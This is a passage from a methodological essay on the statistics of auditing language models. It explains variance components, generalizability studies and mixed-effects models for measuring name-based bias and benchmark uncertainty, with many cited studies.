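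Reversing signs by prompt would not be enough for the running example, because each name belongs to only one group, whereas each simulated shopper answers about both messages. A low-scoring name in group A lowers the group's average on all 40 prompts, so the 40 differences shift together. Reversing their signs one at a time ignores this shared shift, and the false positive rate would be about 18 percent. Shuffling the names between the two groups would account for variation between names but not between prompts, and the rate would be about 10 percent. A mixed-effects model can account for both kinds of variation at once.

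### Projecting the precision of other designs

An auditor can also use the variance formula to plan an audit, by estimating the three variances from a small pilot and then putting other values of *P*, *N* and *R* into the formula to predict how precise other designs would be. This procedure comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and which researchers have mostly used for educational tests. The first step is called a generalizability study, or G-study, and the second a decision study, or D-study.

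For the running example, the projections are:

| Design | Prompts | Names per group | Repeats | Responses per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 20 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.043 |
| Twice the repeats | 40 | 20 | 10 | 8,000 | 0.042 |
| Twice the prompts | 80 | 20 | 5 | 8,000 | 0.038 |
| Twice the names | 40 | 40 | 5 | 8,000 | 0.035 |
| More prompts and names, no repeats | 80 | 50 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.032 |

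Doubling the names helps most because names contribute over half of the variance. The last design does even better with no extra responses, because it replaces repeats with new prompts and names. Preparation time also matters, since an auditor can add names quickly but may need weeks to prepare another 40 realistic applications. The pilot should include repeats, because without them the auditor cannot separate random variation between identical requests from the consistent effects of particular names on particular prompts.

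Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the method to artificial data. In this example, 120 learners of English write to a professor to ask for more time, and three models rate how appropriate each message is. Each model rates every message five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated ratings from the same model and wording agree closely, at a median of .93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and many researchers would check no further.

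The generalizability coefficient measures how well the ratings would hold up under another acceptable wording and model. It is the variance between messages divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For a single rating, this is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = .74. Repeating the rating five times raises the coefficient only to .78, because variation between repeats accounts for 0.108 of the 0.386 error variance. Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models give .88.

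Kishore chose the variances, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about real models. Kishore also made the simulated models reward long messages more than human raters do, and the coefficient did not reveal this bias. The method cannot distinguish a bias shared by every model and wording from a real difference between the messages.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied the approach to real benchmarks under the name total evaluation error. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the choice of questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the instructions for about 3 percent. Messing then compared plans that used the same number of requests. One plan, based on a 30-question pilot, used all 200 available questions before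 adding new wordings. Asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. When more requests were allowed, the pilot-based plan had about half the error of a plan that used only one wording and had nothing left to add after asking all the questions.

Published intervals often reflect only the variation between repeated runs. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, bases its intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

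A projection relies on variances estimated from the pilot, which can be imprecise. A variance estimated from ten units has a 95 percent confidence interval from about half to over three times the estimate, even without other noise. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between the three models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and suggests treating the models as fixed when only a few are available. Treating them as fixed raises the coefficient for four wordings and three models from .93 to .98, but the conclusion then applies only to those three models.

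If the auditor is choosing between adding repeats, prompts or models, the pilot also has to estimate the variance from each one separately. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, gives a formula for deciding whether to add repeats or models, but the variances it reports come from a simpler analysis that treats each combination of model and prompt as one unit. That analysis can show whether repeats are worthwhile, but not whether to add prompts or models.

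### Judge models as a source of variance

If the auditor in the running example asked for written assessments instead of scores, a judge model would have to score the text, and the choice of judge would add more variance.

Messing measured this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models under several wordings of the judging instructions. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average safety rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Compared with one judge and one wording, three of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

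Relying on one judge also makes large samples misleading. Messing had a single judge, using one wording, score pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. The target was the average over three judges and five wordings. With 100 pairs, the 95 percent intervals contained the target about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78 percent of the time, because they had narrowed around that judge's scores.

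The 43.8 percent does not carry over directly to an audit of group differences. If the same judge scores the responses for both groups, its strictness cancels, just as the strength of an application does. The choice of judge still matters if some judges favor one group's responses more than others do. If the contrast varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, using one judge would add 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance, more than all the other sources together, and raise the standard error from 0.043 to 0.066. With three judges, the standard error would be 0.052. More prompts, names or repeats would not reduce the variance that comes from differences between judges.

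In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured a similar term in 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt setup, on a scale from 0 to 5. Some judges scored particular systems higher than other judges did, and adding questions does not average this out, so the generalizability coefficient with one judge has a ceiling. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the ceiling was .60, so no number of questions could raise the coefficient to the conventional target of .80. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling was .798 on MT-Bench and above .80 on the other three sets of questions.

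The scoring method matters even more. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to .986, and one judge was enough. But the judges chose a system's answer 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second. An auditor could show a judge the model's responses for two names on the same application, in both orders, and average the results.

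Judges also give different answers to identical requests. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent judges the same requests to rank ten candidate solutions, a day apart. Agreement between the rankings was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and their plan had required 0.99. Agreement was about as low within a single day, at 0.805, so overnight changes to the model do not explain the inconsistency. The candidates were very close in quality, which made this a hard test. Part of the inconsistency came from sharing a server with other users' requests. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server with software designed to give consistent results, disagreement was low when the server had little traffic and rose 8.4-fold under heavy use.

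Auditors can also make the opposite error and underestimate how much repeats vary. Anand found that 99.8 percent of supposed repeats were identical at first, because the service relaying the requests had stored the first response and returned it again. An auditor who missed this would have estimated the variance between repeats as close to zero. Recording the identifier that comes with each response makes such copies easy to find.

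### Why the largest source differs between studies

Judges contribute most of the variance in Messing's safety data, questions in the MMLU data, and names in the running example. These results do not conflict, because the studies divide up different quantities. In the running example, the residual makes up 97 percent of the variance when an auditor compares one score from each group on the same prompt, but 17 percent when the auditor compares two averages of 4,000 scores. Messing reports shares of the variance of an average, so a source looks small if the design has averaged over it many times.

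The outcome matters as well. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats of each. They then divided up the variance of single responses:

| Source | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 36% | 4% |
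| Models | 41% | 51% |
| Repeats | 11% | 34% |

Interactions between models and prompts account for the rest. Several prompts were meant to encourage original ideas but none asked for a larger number of ideas, which probably explains much of the contrast between the columns. Similarly, an audit that records both a hiring score and the length of the assessment could need many prompts for one outcome and many repeats for the other.

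The size of a prompt effect also depends on what the researcher changes. Haase and colleagues' prompts ranged from simple rewordings to instructions to adopt a creative persona. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares only three prompting strategies and reports that they contributed little variance compared with other sources. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality tests to 13 small models and varied four parts of the prompt separately. In most of the models, changing the task instructions or the symbols for the answer options (for instance, from 1–5 to A–E) shifted the answers more than rewording the question or the persona did. An auditor who had only reworded the questions would have concluded that these models were fairly insensitive to prompts.

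A single prompt can greatly change the estimated share due to prompts. Messing's figure of 3 percent for wording on MMLU comes from four versions of the instructions, with accuracy ranging from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. A fifth version did not ask for the answer as a letter, and many responses were cut off before they gave one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70 percent. Messing excluded that version because it did not specify the same answer format as the others. This makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but someone studying how well models serve ordinary users might want to keep it, since users also leave out instructions.

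## Building a mixed-effects model for an audit

A mixed-effects model, or mixed model, estimates an audit's contrasts and the variance from each source at the same time. The auditor chooses which sources to include, and leaving one out can make the standard errors far too small.

### One language model and two groups

Take the nursing task in the running example, with one language model and only two groups of names, the reference group and group A. That leaves 8,000 scores. An ordinary regression describes each of them as

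score = β₀ + β₁x + e

where x is 0 for a name in the reference group and 1 for a name in group A. The reference group's average is β₀, the contrast is β₁, and e is the residual. This regression treats all 8,000 scores as independent.

Barr, Levy and colleagues build up a mixed model one term at a time in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013), using an experiment on words. The same steps lead to this equation for the audit, where p stands for the prompt and n for the name:

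score = β₀ + u(p) + w(n) + (β₁ + v(p))x + e

- u(p) is the random intercept for the prompt. It is positive for a strong application, which gets high scores under any name.
- w(n) is the random intercept for the name. It is negative for a name that gets low scores on every application.
- v(p) is the random slope for group across prompts. If the average gap is −0.1 points and the gap on one prompt is −0.3, that prompt's v(p) is −0.2.
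- e is the residual, now without the parts due to prompts and names.

In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the matching formula is

```
score ~ group + (1 + group | prompt) + (1 | name)
```

The fixed effects are outside the parentheses. Inside the parentheses, the terms that may differ between units are to the left of the bar, where 1 means the intercept, and the unit is to the right. The software estimates the variance of each kind of deviation and the correlation between u(p) and v(p). This correlation would be nonzero if, for example, the gap were smaller on strong applications.

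The model includes a random slope for group across prompts, but not across names. Barr and colleagues explain that a unit needs a random slope for a factor when the study observes that unit several times at each level of the factor. Every prompt appears with names from both groups, so the data show how the gap between groups varies from prompt to prompt. Each name belongs to only one group, so no data could show how its score changes with group.

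### Why random intercepts are not enough

The table shows how each term affects the standard error of the contrast, given the standard deviations assumed in the previous section (0.15 for the group effect across prompts, 0.10 for names and 0.80 for the residual). The last column gives the false positive rate of a test at the .05 level.

| Random effects in the model | Standard error | False positives |
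|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 31% |
| Intercepts for prompts | 0.018 | 41% |
| Intercepts for prompts and names | 0.036 | 10% |
| The same, plus a slope for group across prompts | 0.043 | 5% |

Adding only an intercept for prompts makes the test worse. The intercept removes the differences between strong and weak applications from the residual, which lowers the standard error. But those differences cancel out of the contrast, so they never contributed to its error.

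A model with intercepts for both prompts and names still assumes that the gap is the same on every prompt, so its standard error omits the variance due to the choice of prompts, 0.15²/40. Adding more names and repeats could push this standard error toward zero, but the true one would never fall below 0.15/√40, or about 0.024.

Using random intercepts without random slopes has led to at least one retraction. A 2015 study linked women's hormone levels to preferences for makeup in photographs of faces, and its authors withdrew it solely because of this mistake, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (Frossard and Renaud, 2020). *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a similar model to compare language models' answers under several conditions, including with and without web search. It gives each prompt a random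 intercept but no slope, which is adequate for conclusions about those particular prompts. But if search helps on some questions and hurts on others, the intervals are too narrow for a claim about prompts in general.

The slope variance also shows how much the gap varies between prompts. If the average gap is −0.1 points and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.15, group A would still score higher than the reference group on about a quarter of prompts. The average gap can even be zero when group A scores higher on some prompts and lower on others.

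### All groups and all language models

With all six groups and eight language models, the fixed part of the formula becomes `group * model`. This produces 48 coefficients: one baseline, five for groups, seven for language models and 35 for interactions. The 40 contrasts for the task are sums of these coefficients. To test whether the group matters at all, the auditor can compare the fit with one that omits the fixed effects of group. Both fits need the same random effects, as the tutorial *Linear models and linear mixed effects models in R with linguistic applications* (2013) points out.

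The random part grows much faster. If every prompt had its own deviation for each of the 48 combinations of group and language model, with all their correlations, the software would have to estimate 48 × 49 / 2 = 1,176 variances and covariances from 40 prompts. A more economical formula has eight variances besides the residual:

```
score ~ group * model
  + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:group)
  + (1 | prompt:model) + (1 | prompt:group:model)
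  + (1 | name) + (1 | name:model)
  + (1 | prompt:name) + (1 | prompt:name:model)
```

A colon means that each combination gets its own deviation. The term for prompt and group is another way to write the random slope, with the same variance for all six groups. Frossard and Renaud recommend a closely related structure. In their simulations, both simpler and more complex structures gave unreliable p-values, even in designs with only three factors.

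The terms that combine prompts with language models allow a prompt to suit one model better than another. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues found large effects of this kind in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tested seven models on questions about images. They labeled and separated the answer options in 48 different ways and changed nothing else. In the worst case, changing the format moved one model from second-lowest to first. A model with 7 billion parameters also beat the 32-billion-parameter model from the same family under 7 of the 48 formats.

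The name-by-model term matters when the auditor asks whether a gap between groups is larger in one language model than in another. Suppose the second language model gives low scores to two names in group A and the first does not. Without this term, the difference could be mistaken for a group effect. Barr and colleagues had advised that an interaction needs no random slope if either factor varies only between units, as group does here because each name belongs to one group. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, called that guideline technically correct but inadequate. An auditor who relied on it to leave out the name-by-model term would get too many false positives.

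The last two terms capture consistent reactions to a particular name on a particular application, which the auditor can estimate thanks to the repeats.

This formula assumes that the deviations and the residual have the same variance in every language model. If one language model answers almost identically each time and another is erratic, the pooled standard error will be too large for the first and too small for the second. For contrasts within a language model, it is safer to fit a separate mixed-effects model to that language model's data, and to use the joint model for comparing language models.

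### Yes-or-no decisions and ratings

If the language model answers yes or no to an interview, the auditor can use a logistic version. It replaces the score with the log-odds of a yes, log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of a yes:

log-odds = β₀ + u(p) + w(n) + (β₁ + v(p))x

This is a generalized linear mixed model. It has no residual term because P already determines how much a yes-or-no answer varies. The lme4 function for fitting it is `glmer`, and the random effects are the same as before.

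β₁ is harder to interpret than a difference in percentage points. A coefficient of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 1.22, which raises a 50 percent chance of an interview to 55 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 95.9 percent. To report a gap in percentage points, the auditor has to convert the predictions to probabilities and average them over prompts and names.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordered categories, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. An ordinal model estimates four thresholds between the five ratings and assumes that a group's effect shifts the log-odds of exceeding each threshold by the same amount. Kuhn and Couch fit one in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* (2025). Three language models each answered 25 questions about R three times, and graders marked every answer incorrect, partially correct or correct. The odds of a better grade were 1.73 times as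 high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.92 to 3.26. Their ordinal model was deliberately minimal, with only a random intercept for each question, so even this wide interval does not account for the possibility that each language model is better at different questions.

The linear model is often adequate for ratings when the question is about average scores, but it becomes misleading when scores pile up at one end of the scale. In that case, Kishore recommends checking the results against an ordinal model and reporting the distribution of scores.

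### Deciding what is random

The estimand determines which effects should be random. A factor is random if the conclusion should extend to levels that the auditor did not test. Frossard and Renaud note that the researcher need not have sampled the levels at random, as long as other levels could have been used instead.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026). They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those. They tested 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

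NIST's overview, *New Report*, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The simplest method averages the results and calculates the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. Its confidence intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include uncertainty from sampling questions, while the benchmark's questions are fixed. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times narrows them, and a generalized linear mixed model narrows them further. All three methods give similar accuracy estimates. Some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but may not in generalized accuracy.

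The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, including one about the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. Keller and colleagues checked the method on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. On real benchmarks nobody knows the generalized accuracy, so a narrower interval there does not by itself show that the method is better. An auditor can check some of these assumptions, for example by looking for prompts or names with extreme estimated deviations.

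The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table-reading task, they answered each question more consistently than on the fallacies task, but their performance varied more from question to question.

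There is more disagreement about whether to treat the audited language models as fixed or random effects. An employer choosing a screening tool, or a regulator investigating one, wants to know about a specific product, which is a reason to treat the models as fixed. Auditors also usually pick well-known systems instead of sampling them. Several models may come from one company or share training data, so eight models can amount to fewer than eight independent draws. The population also changes whenever a developer releases a new model.

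Many papers draw conclusions about language models in general, and for such claims Kishore recommends treating the models as random effects. Suppose the true contrast for group A varies between language models with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Using a sample of eight models then adds 0.10²/8 = 0.00125 to the variance of the average contrast. This alone gives a standard error of 0.035, which adding prompts or names cannot reduce. If the auditor treats the language models as fixed, the paper should name them in its conclusion.

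Fixed effects are the better choice for most audits, because the results for individual products matter and eight products is a small sample for estimating a variance. An auditor who also wants to make a general claim can report the average contrast with the wider standard error.

### The dispute over maximal models

Psychologists disagree about how many random effects to include. Barr and colleagues recommend the maximal model, which has every random intercept, slope and correlation that the design justifies. They argue that researchers should choose the random effects before seeing the data, rather than testing which ones to keep. Experiments are usually designed to detect fixed effects, not random ones, so a test may miss a real random slope because there are too few data. Researchers also have no agreed rules for such tests, so they can choose the version that gives the result they want.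 In Barr and colleagues' simulations, maximal models kept false positives under control and lost little power.

Bates, Kliegl and colleagues reply in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) that the data often cannot support so many terms. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 56 people each responded to 32 items under eight conditions. The maximal model had 72 variances and correlations for people and items combined. The software fitted it after 39,004 iterations, and the estimates looked reasonable. But a principal components analysis, which counts the independent directions of variation in the random effects, showed only four of a possible eight for people and five of eight for items. After they removed the unsupported terms, three variances remained. The conclusions about the fixed effects were the same in every version of the model.

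Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues measured how much power is lost by using a maximal model in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015). They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items in two conditions. When the effect did not vary between people or items, the maximal model gave false positives 3.0 percent of the time and detected a real effect 36.4 percent of the time. A model with only random intercepts gave false positives 5.1 percent of the time and detected the effect 45.5 percent of the time. Most of the difference in power arises because the maximal model in effect applied a stricter threshold. With a threshold that gave 3 percent false positives, the intercepts-only model would have had about 38 percent power.

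Matuschek and colleagues suggest starting with the maximal model and removing terms until the fit becomes significantly worse, using a lenient threshold of .20 to avoid removing too much. When the true slopes were small, this procedure had more power than the maximal model, with only slightly more false positives. Neither side defends using only intercepts when effects vary between units.

With enough prompts, the two approaches lead to largely the same result in an audit. In the running example, each prompt has 100 scores per group, so residual noise gives the gap on one prompt a variance of 0.0128, and true variation between prompts adds 0.0225. With 40 prompts, a test at the .05 level would almost always detect the true variation, and both approaches would keep the slope. If the slope were too small to detect with 40 prompts, leaving it out would barely change the standard error.

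With only five prompts, the same test would miss the slope about half the time, and even a test at the .20 level would miss it 30 percent of the time. When the auditor then drops the slope, the false positive rate for the contrast is about 19 percent. An auditor with few prompts should therefore keep the slope for the contrast being tested, whatever the test shows. Correlations are the safest terms to remove first because, as Barr and colleagues point out, a model without them still accounts for all the variation that can create a false group difference.

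### When the fit fails

Even a correctly specified model needs enough prompts and names. With few units, the estimated standard error is uncertain, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. If the variation between five prompts were the only source of error, the correct multiplier would be 2.78, from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and using 1.96 would give a false positive rate of 12 percent. The lmerTest package calculates approximate degrees of freedom for lme4 models.

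Small samples can also produce a singular fit, in which the software estimates a variance as exactly zero or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. The true variance may still be above zero. With five prompts and the variances of the running example, the estimated slope variance would be zero about 16 percent of the time. The standard error would then be the same as if the auditor had left the slope out, with the same 19 percent false positive rate. The simplest precaution is to use more prompts.

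A logistic model cannot estimate an odds ratio from near-constant responses, such as those of the language model in Helm and Priebe's study that always said yes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn in *Position* (2025) that a simple interval shrinks to zero width on such data. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84 to 100 percent for 20 successes out of 20. If a language model offers an interview under all 20 names in group A, an auditor who treats the names as the independent units cannot rule out that it would reject up to 16 percent of similar names. Applications of middling quality make a better test, because the language model could plausibly accept or reject them.

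Sometimes the software does not converge, meaning it stops without finding a stable best fit. Bates and colleagues attribute this mainly to models that are too complex for the data. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) questions whether the statistical literature supports that link, and lists ways researchers respond, including removing slopes at random and ignoring convergence warnings. A sensible first check is to refit the model with a different optimization algorithm and see whether the estimates agree.

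The running example has 1.92 million rows, and fitting them all at once with crossed random effects could be very slow. The auditor can instead split the data by task and language model and average the repeats. Each combination has 24,000 rows, or 4,800 after averaging, and in a balanced linear model the averages give the same contrasts and standard errors. For yes-or-no answers, the auditor can model the number of yeses out of five repeats. When a linear design is balanced, the auditor can also calculate the variances directly from averages, without iterative fitting. In Kishore's simulated data, the two methods agreed to three decimal places. Bayesian versions often fit where lme4 fails, but they add assumptions about the likely size of each variance.

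### Simpler methods

A mixed model is not always necessary. The table shows what simpler methods would give for one contrast in the running example when the conclusion is meant to cover other prompts and names.

| Method | Standard error | False positives | Sufficient when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each prompt, or cluster by prompt | 0.030 | 18% | Names are fixed, or the cue is not a name |
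| Average within each name, or cluster by name | 0.036 | 10% | Prompts are fixed |
| Cluster by both | 0.043 | 5% | Prompts and names are both numerous |
| Resample prompts and names | 0.050 | 2% | Both are numerous and the outcome is not a simple average |

Averaging works well when only one kind of unit is random. If an auditor states the applicant's group directly instead of using names, the gap on each prompt is a single number, and a t-test on the 40 gaps is enough. Averaging over a second random unit hides its variation. *Data aggregation can lead to biased inferences in Bayesian linear mixed models* (2022) simulated experiments with people and items, and averaged each person's responses over items. The false positive rate rose steadily as the effect varied more between items. Modeling the individual responses avoided this problem.

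Clustered standard errors use the individual responses but allow for correlation between those in the same cluster. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends them for benchmarks with related questions. The method adds a correction to the simple variance of the mean. For every pair of responses in the same cluster, it multiplies their deviations from the overall mean, then sums these products and divides by the square of the number of responses. If responses in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times the simple one on RACE-H, another reading test.

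Clusters in an audit overlap because each response belongs to both a prompt and a name. Two-way clustering adds the variances from clustering by prompt and by name, then subtracts their shared part. In the running example, the variance is 0.030² + 0.036² − 0.018², which gives a standard error of 0.043, the same as the mixed model's. Two-way clustering requires fewer assumptions than a mixed model, but it does not estimate how much the gap varies between prompts.

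Kuhn and Couch call Miller's approach "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", because established regression models already handle such data and extend to other outcomes. Bowyer and colleagues object that its standard errors are too small in small evaluations. In their simulations, even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. With small clustered samples, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. They drew the simulated data from the distributions that the Bayesian model assumed, which favored it, but in tests with other distributions it generally did no worse than the standard method. Standard errors can also be too small in an audit with few prompts or names.

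The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result. Resampling individual responses would wrongly treat them as independent, so the auditor has to resample whole prompts and whole names. Resampling both at once overstates the residual variance about threefold, which explains the larger standard error in the table. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for measures such as the ratio of two groups' interview rates.

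Resampling also fails when there are few clusters. Qiu tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) on math problems made by changing details in a set of templates. When 100 problems came from 50 templates, 95 percent intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, intervals based on 40 tasks from two software projects contained the true score 53 percent of the time, and those based on a single project never did. Small-sample corrections still depend on the few clusters in the data.

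Qiu instead used the variation between templates in a pilot to widen the simple intervals. The multiplier is the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per cluster and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same cluster. This brought coverage to between 93 and 98 percent for average accuracy on the math problems with 50 or fewer templates. For the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage with ten templates was only 76 percent.

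An auditor with few names could borrow ρ from an earlier audit in the same way. In the running example, each name has 200 scores in a task, and the correlation between scores for the same name, after removing differences between prompts, is only about .015. Even so, the multiplier for the standard error is √(1 + 199 × .015), or about 2. Ignoring the correlation would make the standard error half as large as it should be.

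## Users, names and simulated personas

The names in the running example belong to applicants, whom the language model only reads about. To learn how a model treats the people who talk to it, an auditor needs users, and published studies use the word "user" for three different things.

| What the study calls a user | Sampled unit | What a random effect for that unit can generalize to |
|---|---|---|
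| A person who talks to the model | Participant or account | Other people whom the same recruitment or the same log could have included |
| A name attached to a request | Name | Other names that fit the same selection rule |
| A persona that a model plays, or a profile that a model is told about | Profile | Other profiles written the same way, with the same model answering |

A study's sample can be large in one respect and small in another. OpenAI's study of name bias, described below, used over a million real requests but only 15 names for each gender.

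### People who talk to the model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records which of 1,500 people gave each of its 68,371 scores for model responses, or about 46 per person. Some people give high scores to almost everything, so an analysis needs a random intercept for each person. If two scores from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 68,371 scores would estimate the average score about as precisely as 12,500 scores from different people.

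Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited the same people back two years later, and 530 took part. Without knowing which model was which, each person talked to four models side by side in four domains: anything they liked, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. One model was a standard version of Llama. Kirk and colleagues trained two others on the earlier scores. One of these learned from everyone's scores together, and the other also learned each person's preferences. The fourth model had a description of the user in its instructions. Participants rated every conversation from 0 to 100.

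Kirk and colleagues analyzed the ratings with a mixed model that had a random intercept for each participant. The individually trained model scored 5.78 points above standard Llama, with a 95 percent interval from 4.47 to 7.10, and 1.46 points above the model trained on everyone's scores. The data could also support a random slope, because each person rated each model four times:

```
rating ~ model + domain + (1 + model | person)
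```

Suppose the true gap between any two models varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. Based on the published interval, this would raise the standard error of a gap from about 0.67 to 0.77. The 5.78-point advantage would still be clear, but the p-value for the 1.46-point advantage would rise from about .03 to .06. The analysis also omits a term for whether a person's four ratings in one domain tend to be high or low together. If they do, adding that term would shrink the standard error. Only a new fit could show which omission matters more.

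The 530 participants had signed up for paid studies on Prolific and came back after two years. The original sample was disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking. A random effect for participants generalizes to people like these, not to everyone who uses a chatbot.

### When a zero average hides opposite effects

Two models can get the same average rating because people are indifferent between them or because people disagree about which is better. If the gap between the models' ratings averages zero but varies across people with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 16 percent would prefer the first model by more than 10 points, and another 16 percent would prefer the second by more than 10 points.

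Counting the people who rated each model higher would not reveal this, because single ratings are noisy. With four ratings per model and the noise in Kirk and colleagues' data, one person's observed gap between the two models would vary by about 15 points even if everyone's true gap were zero. The variance of the random slope separates real disagreement from this noise, but estimating it requires the same people to try both models more than once.

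Many large experiments show each person only one condition. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults and used 19 models and 707 political issues. A model tried to persuade each person in the treatment group on a randomly chosen issue, while a control group had no such conversation. Participants gave their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers used ordinary regression with the final opinion as the outcome, adjusting for the initial one. They mostly analyzed each round of conversations separately, so each person appeared once and the regression needed no random intercept for participants.

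The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The experiment cannot show how much the effect varied from person to person, because nobody's opinion was measured both with and without the conversation. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points on average. That average could reflect a small gain with nearly everyone, or a larger gain with some people and a loss with others.

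### People crossed with topics

A claim about political persuasion in general also depends on the choice of issues. Suppose the effect of a conversation varied between issues with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 707 issues, the choice of issues alone would add a standard error of 5/√707, or about 0.2 points. The standard error would be 1.6 points with ten issues, as in the first round of Hackenburg and colleagues, and 3.5 points with two, however many people took part. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on only two issues, immigration and the minimum wage, so its results are best read as applying to those two.

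*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports mixed models with a random intercept for each issue, which again leaves out any differences between issues in how well the conversations work. The researchers also repeated the analysis with each issue left out in turn. This check can reveal a result that depends on a single issue, but it does not widen the interval to account for untested issues.

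When people and topics are crossed, the mixed-effects model needs slopes for both. Kirk and colleagues crossed people with domains, but each person wrote their own opening message. Differences between messages are therefore part of the differences within and between people, and the model can't include a separate term for messages.

### Heavy users in logs

In logs of real conversations, a few people can account for much of the data. If 990 people send 10 requests each and 10 people send 1,000 each, those 10 write about half of the 19,900 requests. Variation between users then adds as much error to an average over all requests as it would in a sample of 39 people with equal numbers of requests.

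Averaging over requests also estimates a different quantity from averaging over people. If the model serves the heavy users badly and everyone else well, about half of all requests get a poor response, but only 1 percent of people do. A mixed model with a random intercept for each user weights users in a way that falls between these two averages. For example, if the variance between users is a tenth of the variance between one user's requests, a heavy user in this log counts about twice as much as a light one, compared with 100 times as much when averaging over requests. The auditor should therefore choose the estimand first and then weight the data to match it.

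Sampling can also limit the influence of heavy users. Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, tested how well language models recommend products, news and recipes. From each of eight datasets they drew 100 light users, with 6 to 11 past interactions, and 100 heavy users, with at least 31. Each user supplied one list of ten items to rank, so every user counted equally. But the sample gives the two groups equal weight and leaves out everyone in between, so its averages do not describe the typical user of any of the services.

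### OpenAI's study of names

ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name changes the responses of six OpenAI models. They took the first messages of about 1.1 million real English conversations from paying ChatGPT users and sorted them into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code. For gender, they used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names among US births from 1960 to 2023. For race, they used 40 names for each combination of four races and two genders.

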